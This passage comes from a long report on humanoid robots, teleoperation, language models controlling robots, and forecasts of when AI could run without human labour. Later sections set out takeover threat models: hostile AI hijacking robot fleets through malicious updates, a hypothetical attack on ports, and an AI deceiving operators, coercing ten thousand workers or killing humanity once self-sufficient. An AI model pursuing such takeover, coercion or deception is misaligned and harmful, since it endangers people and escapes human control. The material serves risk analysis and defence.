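| Apptronik | Up to 1,000 for GXO | – | Pilots and trials | Robotics & Automation News |

For the practical embodiment objection, the most important figure is how many humanoids do a job without human help, and it is also the figure companies are least willing to give. Nexithon Technologies finds that no one publishes how many totes a Digit moves per hour, how much of the time it is running, or what share of its tasks need a person. A robot may do the main movement by itself while staff fix its mistakes, restart it and bring it supplies. Such a robot would count as working, but an AI that had only robots like this would still need the staff.

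### A warehouse in Georgia and a tablet line in Nanchang

Digit has the longest commercial record of any humanoid. At a GXO warehouse in Flowery Branch, Georgia, where Agility lists three robots, it has moved more than 100,000 totes since 2024. Over two years, 100,000 totes would average about 140 a day, which a person moving one a minute would finish in less than two and a half hours. This average is weak evidence of Digit's top speed, because the robots probably did not work every day and the total may be out of date, but it does show that the job has been small. Sellers also calls 100,000 totes a small volume for a large distribution centre.

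Agility reports that its robot Digit moved about 25,000 totes at the plants of Schaeffler, a maker of car parts, with roughly 98 percent accuracy. If that means Digit mishandled one tote in fifty, there were about 500 failures, and somebody presumably had to deal with most of them.

GXO is satisfied enough with Digit to put it in two more warehouses in early 2027. But its chief executive, Patrick Kelleher, has said the company has not yet earned a return on its humanoids and expects one in a couple of years.

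AgiBot ran a shorter, more intense test in Nanchang from 23 to 28 June 2026. Eight robots worked around the clock on a tablet production line at Longcheer Technology, loading, unloading and moving parts. They also sorted acceptable products from defective ones, with a 100 percent success rate according to AgiBot. The first workstation took about four months to set up, while later copies took one to two weeks. If that holds for other factories, the time needed to train robots will be a much smaller obstacle wherever many production lines are alike.

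Eight robots can work at most 1,152 hours in six days, which is too little to show how the machines wear. AgiBot's executives, who supplied these figures, did not say how fast a human worker does the job or how often staff stepped in. Nexithon Technologies describes another Chinese trial, in which a robot called G2 completed 2,283 tasks in eight hours without an error and cut the time for handling a seat-belt component from 18 seconds to 12.9.

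Figure's robots lasted much longer at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, where they loaded more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts over 11 months. That was about three parts for each of the more than 30,000 cars they helped to make. Figure then retired them, and BMW is now testing another company's humanoid in Leipzig.

Each of these robots did one kind of task in one controlled area. Wang said that success rates near 100 percent in such a setting fall sharply if the object or surroundings change, and laboratory tests showed a similar drop. He would consider it a breakthrough if a robot could complete about 80 percent of tasks in 80 percent of unfamiliar places when told what to do. He expects this in two to three years if all goes well, or possibly in five to ten.

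### Valuations and revenue

Investors have put billions of dollars into humanoids, and two companies that sold shares to the public in 2026 raised about $1.4 billion between them. Most American manufacturers, including Figure and Apptronik, are still private and do not publish their accounts, but Agility had to publish its accounts because it went public.

Agility listed on the Nasdaq on 5 November by merging with a special purpose acquisition company (SPAC), a shell company that raises money from the public before it has a business to buy. The merger valued Agility at $2.5 billion. Agility raised roughly $465 million: $164 million from the SPAC, $201 million from a group led by the electronics manufacturer Foxconn, and $100 million from an earlier funding round (Rojas, 2026, *Agility Robotics becomes first public pure-play humanoid robot maker*).

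The total could have been higher, but the shell company's shareholders withdrew about three-fifths of the roughly $420 million it held. They had the right to take their money back instead of owning part of Agility. 智东西's *开盘大涨近80%！美国人形机器人第一股来了* (2026) ("America's first humanoid robot stock") also reports that Agility had already raised about $401 million by June, from backers including NVIDIA and Amazon.

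Agility's revenue is tiny compared with these sums. It sold $310,000 of goods and services in 2024 and $1.8 million in 2025. Its operating loss in 2025 was $140 million, and its valuation is about 1,400 times its 2025 sales. In the first half of 2026 it took in $174,362 and sold no robots.

Agility's forecasts depend on an order worth more than $300 million to rent 1,000 of the next Digit robots over three years. The order comes from a single customer that is a related party, meaning it has other ties to Agility, and is conditional on the robots meeting agreed specifications. The customer also gains rights to buy Agility shares as it deploys the robots, which gives it a reason to sign unrelated to how well Digit works.

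A rented Digit costs about $8,500 a month. That works out to about $14 an hour if the robot works 20 hours every day, which is cheap compared with American wages, but about $49 an hour if it works a single eight-hour shift five days a week. Whether renting one makes sense therefore depends heavily on how much it works, how fast it is and how often it needs help, and nobody publishes these figures.

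Unitree, by contrast, makes a profit. Its revenue was 1.7 billion yuan (about $255 million) in 2025, and it grew 70 percent in the third quarter of 2026 from a year earlier. But eWeek's *Humanoid Robots Go Public* reports that 73.6 percent of its humanoid revenue comes from research and education, and a university that buys a humanoid to study may be happy with one that cannot yet do a job. The same article reports that Unitree's average price fell from about $85,000 in 2023 to $25,000 in 2025. This is good evidence that the company has learned to make humanoids cheaply, though part of the fall may come from selling smaller models.

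Unitree's shares rose 460 percent on their first day of trading, 19 August. They opened about 15 percent lower the next day, when Wang gave his speech, according to Caixin's *王兴兴称机器人工厂工作暂时不能大规模推广 宇树开盘大跌约15%* (2026) ("Wang Xingxing says factory robots cannot yet roll out widely"). By late October the company was worth about 281 billion yuan, according to Caixin, or about 165 times its 2025 revenue. Yicai Global's *Unitree Drops as Profit Shrinks 17%, R&D Expenses Surge 250%* (2026) puts Unitree's share price at 465 times its earnings per share, compared with 38.5 times for the average maker of general equipment.

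### Whether investment is evidence of capability

The surge in investment mainly shows what people expect humanoids to do. Unitree lost about 200 billion yuan of market value within days of its listing, although its robots were as capable as before. Experts quoted in *Unitree's post-IPO stock pullback tests how investors value humanoid robot pioneer commercialization* (Zhang, 2026) attributed the fall to changed expectations rather than any change in the business. Agility's valuation also depends on expectations, because its present sales could not justify it. It plans about 800 new Digit robots in 2027 and up to 25,000 by 2035.

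Investors might know more than the public because companies can show them private tests, so their investments are some evidence about how well the robots work. But an investor does not need to believe that a robot works now, or even that it probably will, because a small chance of replacing much of the world's manual labour could justify a large bet.

Investment can also help produce the capability investors hope for. Unitree raised its research spending by 250 percent in the third quarter, mostly to develop AI models, and plans to spend 2 billion yuan from its listing on them. Brooks would expect much of this kind of spending to fail if it goes toward more video, but some could pay for touch sensors and better hands.

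Customers who keep paying after a trial provide better evidence of capability, especially if they have no stake in the manufacturer. GXO's decision to use Digit at two more sites is the best public example so far. However, GXO is also working with two other robot makers, Apptronik and Reflex Robotics, and has not yet made money from any humanoid.

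## Teleoperation and language models as remote operators

Humanoid makers rarely reveal how often people help their robots, and some of that help is teleoperation from another city or country. A robot that needs this help still depends on people. But if an operator can do a job through the robot, the robot's body is good enough for that job, and the operator does not have to be human.

### Cameras, headsets and matching arms

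The robot sends camera images over a network to the operator, whose movements travel back as commands. Some operators wear a virtual reality headset and hold controllers that track their hands. Others move an arm that matches the robot's. *I Gave My OpenClaw Agent a Physical Body* describes a fairly cheap kit in which a person moves one arm using a handle and trigger, and a second arm follows it.

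Equipment for teleoperating a robot arm no longer costs much. *Building a robotics research setup that lives next to my desk* (Plappert, 2026) describes an industrial-grade arm, two cameras and teleoperation controls that together cost less than €5,000, excluding tax and computing. The tabletop set-up Plappert worked with at OpenAI around 2020 cost roughly ten times as much.

Delay is harder to remove. If a robot's hand moves at 50 centimetres a second and the signal takes a fifth of a second to go out and back, the hand travels 10 centimetres before any correction can reach it, even if the operator reacts instantly. Operators therefore move the hand slowly, or move it a little and wait.

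Companies use teleoperation both to record demonstrations for training and to sell work that a robot cannot yet do alone. NEO, a home humanoid from the Norwegian-American company 1X, costs $20,000, or $499 a month. Mielnik (2026), in *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód* ("They made a video about the robot's hands"), reports that operators would control it at first, which raised doubts about customers' privacy. Компьютерра's *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры* (2026) ("Humanoids have finally come to apartments") reports that by October 2026 NEO was on sale and working under the control of an operator in a headset.

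A remote operator can serve as a backup for robots in shops. By 2025, Telexistence robots were restocking drinks in Tokyo convenience stores while workers in Manila monitored them and took control through a headset when a robot dropped something.

### Telling a weak body from a weak operator

When a robot fails at a job, the problem may be its body or its control, and teleoperation helps to tell which. If a person can do the job through the robot, its motors, hands and cameras are good enough, and the problem is its control. If a practised operator fails too, the hardware is probably at fault. Failure is weaker evidence than success, though, because delay or a badly placed camera can make an operator fail even with a good arm.

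By this test, many robot bodies are better than their unaided performance suggests. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, a designer of tasks for humanoids recalls thinking a robot would need force sensors to insert a key or spread peanut butter. Physical Intelligence's robots did both with cameras and simple grippers, after enough demonstrations. Their success also weakens Brooks's argument that dexterity needs touch, at least for those two tasks.

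Researchers can run a similar test by keeping the same robot and changing its control program. Toropov (2026), in *Modern LLMs as robot control policies*, tried several control methods on the same real two-armed robot. On a test of choosing the right object, conventional control software succeeded 30 percent of the time, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, steering the arms from camera images, succeeded 90 percent of the time. When Astra instead had to pick from a menu of ready-made movements described in text, it succeeded only 25 percent of the time on an easier test.

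Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026), in *Claude plays robotics*, found a similar effect in simulation. They gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview a cursor that it could move over the picture from the gripper's camera to find out what an object was and how far away it was. Its success rate on ten kitchen tasks rose from 6 to 32 percent.

Some jobs do need a better body. Most operators cannot feel what the robot touches, so they work rather like the woman with numbed fingertips in Brooks's video. 1X has since given NEO hands that sense touch and control their force, but Vargas (2026) judges in *Home robots can already walk* that the robot still needs reliable autonomy before it can handle everyday chores.

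Passing the test does not make a robot worth using, because a person operating it remotely may complete the task very slowly. *Introducing PhAIL* argues that most robot tests count successes at household tasks, while warehouse managers need to know how fast, reliable and consistent a machine is over hundreds of runs.

A video of a robot at work can show what its body can do without showing whether a person is controlling it. Token Runner's *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026) checked ten videos from robot makers in October 2026. Three, all from Figure, were labelled autonomous, and one was partly labelled. Five had no indication of whether the robot was acting alone, and the last had no captions to check. None of the ten indicated when a person was steering.

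### A program in the operator's seat

A language model can take the operator's place by receiving the camera images and sending back commands. Isola (2026), in *Robot-Use Agents*, compares such a model to a puppeteer. Most robots now run an onboard model that engineers have customised for that type of machine, which makes adding intelligence slow and deliberate. A model in the cloud could control many kinds of robot, and the robots would need at most a software update to give it access to their sensors and actuators. Isola expects robots controlled this way to perform worse than specialised ones for now, but thinks intelligence could spread to them much faster.

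Researchers first tried language models as planners. Google's SayCan system, from 2022, could break "clean up the spill" into steps such as getting a rag, but other software had to move the arm. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, can also choose the gripper's positions. Williams (2026), in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, describes how it painted a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge with a cheap robot arm, improving over five attempts. Astra briefly led a robot-control benchmark ahead of specialised models, including π0.5. One roboticist Williams interviewed thought a single large model might eventually do both the reasoning and the movement. Another objected that Astra reacts too slowly to sudden changes and is far too large to run on board a robot.

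Speed is the main difference between this operator and a human one. Berman and colleagues estimate that controlling a legged robot's joints in real time takes about 83 commands a second, while the language models they tested took 2.5 to 5 seconds to give one. In that time, the hand in the earlier example would travel more than a metre. The researchers paused their simulator between commands so that this delay would not affect the results, but none of the models could get a collapsed humanoid to its feet.

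A common solution is to have the language model choose the actions and a smaller program control fast movement. In *HomeBody*, Huh, Gu and colleagues (2026) connected GPT Astra to a real Unitree G1 humanoid through a library of skills for walking, picking things up and opening drawers. In an unfamiliar kitchen, and with no training for it, the robot gathered coffee bags, threw away spoiled cartons and used stored images of the room to fetch medicine that was out of view.

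### A simulated humanoid and a robot dog

Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) reports a broader test on a simulated G1 with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. Each model attempted ten household and light industrial tasks. It first had five practice episodes per task and could keep only the notes and code it wrote during them. The test then used ten new scenes that changed the room, the lighting and details such as the melody to play on a toy piano.

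OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in the most episodes, 61 of 100, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol with 41. Astra succeeded every time at playing the piano, adding numbers on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart that arrived on a conveyor. Every model walked the robot to its goal in every navigation episode. But across all models, the robot put only five dishes in the dishwasher rack in 90 episodes, and it put no laundry in the washing machine.

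Having a person steer the same simulated robot could show whether the poor laundry results came from its hands or from the models. Astra's score of 61 also applies to one particular set of controls. Berman and colleagues found that a model's performance depends as much on the robot and the method of control as on the model. The Decoder's *AI models fail at robot control without human-designed building blocks* reports the same dependence, although one agent system with only basic commands matched or beat human-written code on four of seven tasks.

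Another simulated test helps explain the uneven results. 华尔街见闻's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* ("Upset at RoboColiseum") reports that four language models beat specialised robot models at following instructions and understanding space, but all four lost to one of the robot models at general manipulation, such as opening doors and pouring. One model recognised a pot but gripped it awkwardly. When the testers told it to hold the handles, it lifted the pot with both hands.

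Results on real robots are poorer. *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), by Playground, a company that ranks robot models, reports that the best language model finishes about one in ten of the hardest tasks on one benchmark, at about 30 minutes and $115 per completed task. Playground calculates that the leading model's odds of outscoring π0 have doubled every five weeks since September, compared with every five months over the previous two years. If the faster pace held for another year, the best model would finish nine in ten of those tasks in about three minutes each. At the slower pace, it would finish about a quarter. The faster estimate rests on less than three months of data, and two models released eight days apart account for most of the gain.

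Anthropic's experiments with a robot dog show how quickly a model can go from assisting people to operating a robot. *Project Fetch* (2025) randomly split eight Anthropic employees, none of them robotics experts, into two teams that tried to program robot dogs to fetch beach balls. The team that could use Claude took about half as long as the other, and was the only one to make substantial progress towards getting a dog to fetch the ball by itself. With only one team on each side, the result could depend heavily on who was on which team.

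In the second phase, Claude worked largely without people. *Anthropic's robodog test shows physical agentic AI is arriving*, published by OraCore, reports that Claude Opus 4.7 completed every task that at least one human team had finished. Anthropic adds that the models still had trouble moving the ball precisely, and that no task required them to control the dog's joints. When Berman and colleagues put several models in charge of a real robot dog, none completed a loop of the office corridors. One model saw its target reflected in a glass door and sent the dog charging at the door until someone stopped it.

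### A software update away

If a program can operate other people's robots, any robot sold for ordinary work might become a body for a hostile AI. *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the research organisation RAND, warns that millions of robots may be "a software update away from embodying AI-enabled adversaries".

1. People will buy millions of robots, including cars, drones and humanoids, for ordinary reasons.
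2. An attacker can take over a robot by hacking it or sending it a malicious update, and many robots may share the same flaw.
3. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a person can, could exploit such a flaw and direct many robots at once.
4. Robots that move well, have dexterous hands and carry enough computing power to run AGI could then do a wide range of harmful things.

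Therefore, selling such robots widely could create a weakness that a hostile state, or an AGI acting for itself, could use for a catastrophic attack.

Vermeer and colleagues imagine an attack on the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach, in which robots and drones carry explosives to oil and gas tanks while driverless vehicles block the roads and railways. Repairs might be slow because robots had already replaced many of the trained repair workers.

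The worst case requires all four steps. An attacker who takes over a robot vacuum cleaner gains very little, and humanoids capable of general work are still rare. The paper acknowledges that experts disagree about when AGI will arrive. It says the benefits of robots will probably outweigh the risks in most settings, and that existing security practices could reduce those risks if people applied them properly.

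Requiring a robot to have enough computing power to run AGI may be stricter than necessary, because an AI in the cloud needs only a connection to the robot to control it. Isola warns that this connection could be vulnerable to hackers, and a robot built for teleoperation already sends out its camera images and accepts commands from elsewhere. But defenders can stop a remote operator by cutting the connection, which would not stop a robot that carried its own AI.

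Vermeer and colleagues propose that robots accept updates only through a cable at an authorised charging station, and wireless commands only from authorised controllers. They also want makers to give each robot only the abilities its job requires. These measures would make a mass hijacking much harder, but limiting a robot's abilities conflicts with the purpose of a humanoid, which is to do any job. They warn that outright bans would be hard to enforce, because inspectors would have too many robots to check and companies could obey the wording of a ban while evading its purpose.

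Security measures can also conflict. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson point out that shutting down a fleet may require someone to visit many warehouses, hospitals and homes. A permanent network connection would make this easier but create its own security and privacy risks. Requiring a cable for updates would keep out some attackers but slow urgent repairs.

### Whether the operator has to be human

For now, teleoperation mainly shows that the robots still depend on human labour, even when the operator works in another country. 1X would not need operators in headsets if its software could do the chores reliably. An AI that wanted to use such robots would have to persuade or deceive the operators, or take over their controls and operate the robots itself.

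Teleoperation weakens the argument of Richards and colleagues that robotics must advance slowly because somebody has to build every machine. Where a person can already do a job through a robot, the remaining problem is mostly software, and developers could deploy a better model to every suitable connected robot without building new ones. So far this applies to slow jobs in which mistakes do little harm, such as painting a picture or tidying a kitchen. It does not yet extend to charging, cleaning and repairing the robots, which people still do in person.

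## What it would take for AI to do without human labour

People charge, clean and repair the robots that AI can operate, and they run the power stations and chip plants that AI depends on. In January 2026 Cotra proposed "self-sufficient AI" as a milestone for the end of this dependence. The term means a population of AI systems, together with the machines that power, build and repair them, that could go on making copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died.

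The definition requires growth as well as survival. An AI that ran for decades on the solar panels and chips people had left behind, until these ran out, would not meet it. Whether AI meets the definition depends on what people have built as well as on what AI can do. An AI able to run a whole electricity grid would not qualify if people still did the repairs and no robots existed to take over. Cotra expects only a short delay between AI having the necessary abilities and meeting the definition, because AI companies and their suppliers will race to automate their own work. She doubts that regulation, culture or physical obstacles would hold them up for more than a couple of years.

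### Weaker milestones

AI could become dangerous well before it became self-sufficient. It needs only one suitable machine or one helpful person to cause physical harm, and only for as long as the harm takes. Holding power would require people to keep obeying it. Cotra finds it plausible that AI systems could take over the world and keep firm control while still relying on humans for important physical work. Later, AI might need only a small number of people.

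In a later post in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra measures progress by how much an industry would produce without people. Farms would produce nothing, because tractors do not plough fields by themselves, though farmers without machines would probably lose well over 90 percent of their harvest. Cotra says an industry reaches adequacy when machines alone can produce anything at all. It reaches parity when losing the AI would reduce output more than losing the people, and supremacy when output would rise if the people left.

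AI starts to become self-sufficient at roughly the point where it reaches adequacy in AI production, which includes making chips and generating power. Cotra thinks AI is very close to adequacy in AI research and may have passed it, but will take longer to get there in physical production. People may not notice when AI reaches adequacy, because no company would hand over its work to machines that could only just manage it.

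### The chain that has to keep running

AI first needs electricity. Power stations need fuel, and somebody eventually has to make and fit new parts for every plant and cable. Data centres also need electricians, pipefitters, welders and cooling technicians, according to *GenAI's Human Infrastructure Challenge*, a study of skilled labour by the think tank CSIS.

Chips wear out too, and AI Impacts, a research group, puts the working life of GPUs, the chips that run most AI, at about five to seven years. To replace them, an AI would have to mine very pure quartz, turn it into silicon wafers and print circuits on them in a plant that costs $10 billion to $25 billion. The most advanced chips require printing machines that weigh 180 tons, cost about $300 million each and come from a single company, according to *Why AGI May Not Significantly Accelerate Chip Manufacturing*, an essay by an engineer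 at a Samsung chip plant.

These places are far apart. Globaïa's *AI Chain*, a map of the industry, marks 394 sites, including a source of quartz in North Carolina, cobalt mines in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and the Dutch town where the printing machines are built. Goods have to move between them on ships and lorries, which also need repair. Robots that did all this work would also need mines and factories to produce them.

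An AI that killed everyone before this chain could run without people would destroy what it depends on. Cotra therefore treats self-sufficiency as a requirement for AI to wipe out humanity and survive. AI Impacts adds that an AI could not be confident of its skills until it had tested them, and that people would probably notice it practising chip manufacture, even if they could not tell that it was lying about its aims.

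A reader commented on the AI Impacts post that it overlooks partial solutions an AI in this position would look for. The AI might use what people left behind, since it would inherit every chip, solar panel and spare part on Earth. With enough capable robots, it might have years to learn how to make more. This would still be very risky, because the robots would have to secure a power supply before the grid failed. The post's argument also assumes that the AI cares about its long-term future, though AI Impacts concedes that some intelligent beings choose to destroy others along with themselves.

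### Cotra and Lee's forecasts

In the 2026 debate *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee disagree by decades about when the chain could run by itself. Cotra works at METR, which measures what AI models can do, and Lee writes about AI and robotics for the newsletter Understanding AI.

Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years, and in January she wrote that it might arrive within five. Lee gives it less than a 10 percent chance within twenty years. His median estimate is fifty years, and he sees a 10 to 20 percent chance that it will never happen. He is cautious partly because delivery robots and driverless cars have spread more slowly than he expected.

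Cotra and Lee disagree first about what holds humanoids back. Cotra leans towards thinking that the problem is the robots' AI rather than their bodies. If so, a better model could make many existing robots useful at once. Lee had said he would not be surprised if AI had the necessary intelligence within ten years, but he thinks robot hands lack the touch and fine control of human hands, and that the robots use too much energy, break too often and cost too much to repair.

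Teleoperation gives some support to Cotra's view on hands, because people controlling robots with simple grippers have done jobs that the robots could not do alone. It has little bearing on durability, since an hour's demonstration shows hardly anything about wear.

Lee imagined a robot that has to go back to the factory after a week because a motor in its elbow has worn out, whereas a human body can work for decades. Cotra asked whether he would extrapolate the trend if the number of robots as good as human bodies were doubling every year. He said he would trust such a trend for manufacturing costs, which fall predictably as production grows, but not for reliability. Waymo's driving software could handle 99 percent of cases ten years ago, he said, but it was very hard to forecast when it would reach 99.99 percent.

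Breakdowns that would ruin a business might not stop an AI. Suppose a robot works for W hours between failures and each repair takes R hours of robot labour, including the labour of making the parts. Repairs take up a fraction R/W of the hours the fleet works. If each robot fails every 100 hours and takes 10 hours to fix, a tenth of the fleet's work goes to repairs, which is a large but sustainable share. If R is greater than W, the robots cannot keep up with their own repairs.

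Lee's point about repair costs is therefore better evidence that companies will not buy many robots than that robots could not maintain one another. He accepts that an AI that needed only a thousand bodies could cope with weekly breakdowns, but he thinks it would need far more.

### The last 1 percent

Lee expects specialised machines to do 95 to 99 percent of many jobs, with people doing the rest. A robot bolted to a factory floor is cheap and durable, and it costs less to have someone bring it a box of parts than to build a robot that can walk. But the remaining work is spread across the world, and somebody has to be there to do it, whether at a mine in Chile, up a telephone pole or in a crawl space. Lee thinks that even a society in which AI made all the important decisions would need something like tens of millions of human workers, though he is unsure of the number.

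Cotra guesses that AI today needs the labour of tens of millions of people. She suggested that thousands might be enough if millions of robots did the rest of the work.

An AI that can do 99 of 100 essential jobs still needs human labour, so the date of self-sufficiency depends on the last essential job to be automated. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to become able to do the remaining jobs at around the same time, much as language models learned to code, converse and write essays together. Robot foundation models do not yet generalise that well, so this remains a prediction.

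### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

Some of the knowledge that keeps the chain running may exist only in people's heads. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished but the machines and textbooks remained, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the plants. His reason is that thousands of specialists in Taiwan know which settings a particular machine needs.

Cotra replied that companies will train AI on this work because automating it is profitable, and that a sufficiently intelligent AI could learn as a newcomer does, by reading, experimenting and doing the job badly at first. Lee questioned the profit motive because he suspected that chip makers had already automated the routine tasks and kept people mainly to fix the machines.

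The Samsung engineer confirms that suspicion, writing that the most advanced plants run automatically except for maintenance and repair. Technicians are also fairly quick to train. An entry-level course can take 8 to 10 weeks and a full qualification two years, which suggests that much of what they know can be taught, as long as experienced people are there to teach it.

Getting a new manufacturing process to work is harder. The engineer explains that a change at step 50 can cause a defect at step 350, that nobody can simulate all these interactions, and that one wafer can take months to pass through the plant. An AI could learn by trial and error if it had years of electricity and spare parts, but it would not have that long if people had just died and the grid was failing.

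### Machines that grow

AI might also become self-sufficient without robots. Cotra imagines superintelligent systems directing people and robots in biological laboratories to make tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. AI might eventually run on microscopic machines that multiply within hours, as bacteria do, using common elements such as carbon and oxygen. Such an AI would not need chip plants, quartz mines or dexterous humanoids.

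Lee accepts that enough clever AIs would probably find some solution, but thinks it could take decades. He compares the problem to flight. Engineers can build aeroplanes that outdo birds in some respects, but they are nowhere close to building a bird, with its energy efficiency and ability to land on a branch. A finger that heals after a cut may be just as far beyond ordinary manufacturing.

Bacteria are proof that small things can copy themselves quickly, but not that anyone can design one that runs an AI or builds what an AI needs. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) puts nanotechnology last in its sequence, after fully automated robot factories. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) calls for harder thinking about the jump from automated AI research to technologies like nanotechnology. It quotes Cotra's view that molecular nanotechnology would probably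 arrive a year or two after a vast population of superhuman AI agents starts inventing things.

This expectation explains much of the gap between the two forecasts. Lee reasons mostly from machines that human engineers developed, while Cotra expects far more intelligent systems to do the engineering. Past robots are poor evidence of how much difference that would make.

Cotra and Lee largely agree on what to watch. Both would track how many humanoids there are and what they can do, and Lee would look especially at their cost and ease of repair. If robotics advanced quickly but companies still built few humanoids, he would conclude that people were still doing an essential part of the work. He would expect self-sufficiency sooner if humanoids were cheap and reliable, even with poor hands, because people could fit the world's machines with bigger knobs that they could grip.

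Cotra would also like someone to map the entire process of producing AI, count the people it cannot run without, and track that number over time. Rising humanoid shipments are only slight evidence for her forecast, because most of those robots do not yet do real-world work.

### Workers who take instructions from AI

An AI without robots could make better use of people. Forethought calls this AI-directed human labour and expects it to come before robot factories, because it requires only better thinking. Workers would carry phones or other devices with cameras and microphones. An AI would watch them work, advise each one in real time, redesign the work of whole factories and coordinate large projects.

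In what it labels a rough research note, Forethought estimates that this could raise physical output about tenfold:

2 × 3 × 2 = 12, or roughly 10

The first factor of 2 is for more productive workers, since the best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average. The factor of 3 is for better organisation, since top firms are about three times as productive as average ones. The last factor of 2 is for people who switch to manual work after AI takes over their office jobs.

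Multiplying these numbers probably counts some gains twice, since top firms may be productive partly because they employ the best workers. These firms may also own better machines, which advice through an earpiece cannot supply. An AI can tell a beginner which valve to turn, but it cannot give the beginner the manual skill that comes with practice. The true gain could be well below tenfold and still be very large.

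AI may not need robots to control a society. Lee thinks it could run a whole society by directing people who wear cameras and earpieces, a decade or more before robots could do everything people do at a reasonable cost. This assumes that the people would go along with it, and he hopes they would not. Robots would matter to such an AI because it would no longer have to keep people willing or afraid.

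AI direction would also weaken the position of individual workers. The only technician who knows how to fix a machine can stop production by walking out. If an AI can talk almost anyone through the repair, it can replace that technician, so workers would have to strike together. An AI that saw and heard everything through their cameras might well learn of a strike in advance.

AI would also need fewer workers, but still more than a small group of followers. The first two factors in Forethought's estimate imply that each worker could produce six times as much. If AI needed 30 million people today, that gain would cut the number to 5 million.

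### The trades an AI economy would need

An economy without people would not have to do everything people do now. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, calculates what an economy would look like if it only reproduced itself. The calculation uses the US government's 2017 input-output tables, which record what each of about 400 industries buys from the others. Binder replaces the workers in each industry with computing power, adds robots where the work is physical, and finds the mix of industries that would grow fastest if all output went into further growth.

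In simplified form, the outputs of all the industries, written together as x, have to satisfy

x = Ax + (g + δ)Kx

Here A gives the materials each industry uses up, K the machines and buildings it needs, δ the rate at which these wear out, and g the growth rate. The equation leaves nothing for consumers. Binder puts the highest possible g at about one doubling a year, and the matching x gives the size of each industry at that rate.

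This economy would mostly be heavy industry, producing machinery, materials, energy and factories. AI would therefore have to take over construction, machining and assembly, including jobs such as operating excavators and cranes. It would not have to replace doctors, lawyers or babysitters, because this economy has no patients, clients or children. Even if AI never makes a good nurse, that is no reason to think it will always need people.

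An industry's size is a poor guide to its importance. Mining makes up only about 1 percent of output, but the rest of the economy could not keep growing without metal.

The study assumes that machines can do all the necessary work, so it cannot show that they can. It also relies on averages, which can hide a single crucial supplier, such as the company that makes the most advanced chip-printing machines. In the discussion under *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a more technical account of the same work, one reader argued that chip production could well be the limit on growth. Binder was sceptical but conceded that a larger sector in the tables might hide such a bottleneck. Another reader suggested that older chips would be much easier to mass-produce. An AI that wanted independence more than speed might be able to run on them.

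Binder also argues that a few tasks that machines cannot do would not matter much at first. If people still had to do one task in 20, those who had done the other 19 could switch to it, and production could grow twentyfold before workers ran short. This is a good answer to someone who thinks the last few tasks would prevent rapid growth. It does not answer Lee, because the AI would still be unable to survive without the people doing those tasks.

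### Ten thousand workers

Suppose machines do almost everything and an AI needs only ten thousand people, some willing and some coerced. By Cotra's definition the AI is not self-sufficient, because its growth would stop if they died. But it could kill everyone else and carry on. Cotra argues that once the number needed falls to thousands or hundreds, a small group of coerced people or willing defectors becomes a serious part of how AI might take over.

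The AI's security would depend on where these people were. It could guard ten thousand people in one town far more easily than the same number at mines, ports and power stations on several continents. If they were spread evenly over the 394 sites on Globaïa's map, each site would have about 25 people. Roughly six would be on duty at a time if they worked ordinary hours and the site never closed, so a few illnesses could stop a plant.

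The AI would also have to keep more than ten thousand people alive, unless its robots could look after them. Workers need food and medical care, and somebody has to replace them when they grow old. Binder's economy leaves out most of these services because it has no people to serve, but an AI that relied on human workers would need to restore some of the services.

An AI would find willing workers more easily if it did not need today's experts. AI Impacts thinks that winning over all the people with the relevant skills, who live in many countries, would be much harder than winning over a smaller group that the AI could select. If an AI can talk beginners through skilled work, it can choose recruits for their loyalty and train them afterwards.

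Coerced workers could sabotage their work without openly refusing to do it. The Samsung engineer warns that a robot could cause enormous losses in a chip plant by mistaking one seal for a very similar one and fitting the wrong one. A prisoner could fit the wrong seal on purpose. The AI's cameras might catch some of this sabotage, but the AI would still have a strong reason to replace such workers with robots as soon as it could.

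Richards and colleagues expected a superintelligent AI to preserve humanity because it would depend on people. If AI needed only ten thousand workers, it would have that reason to preserve only those workers and the people who support them. Whether the reason extends to everyone else depends on how many workers AI needs, and Cotra can currently only guess at that number.

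## The record of robotics forecasts

Cotra and Lee disagree by decades about when AI could do without human labour, partly because they read the history of robotics differently. That history bears on premise 3 of the practical embodiment objection, that AI will continue to lack bodies. Since the 1960s, people have published forecasts that give dates for advances in robotics. Most of the forecasts whose dates have passed were too early, though a few important ones were too late.

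### Thinking machines, empty factories and home robots

In 1965 the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon wrote in *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. That deadline passed 41 years ago. The programs of Simon's day could prove theorems and play board games, which most people find hard. Brooks writes in a 2018 history of the field that researchers chose such problems partly because solving them required little sensing or movement. To give a computer a picture in the early 1960s, a researcher had to print a photograph, fix it to a rotating drum and measure its brightness point by point.

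In 1963 Larry Roberts showed that a program could find the edges of wooden blocks in a carefully lit scene. For decades afterwards, many researchers gave their programs the positions or edges of blocks as input and assumed that someone could solve vision. Their programs could plan how to stack imaginary blocks, but this ability was of little use in a real kitchen.

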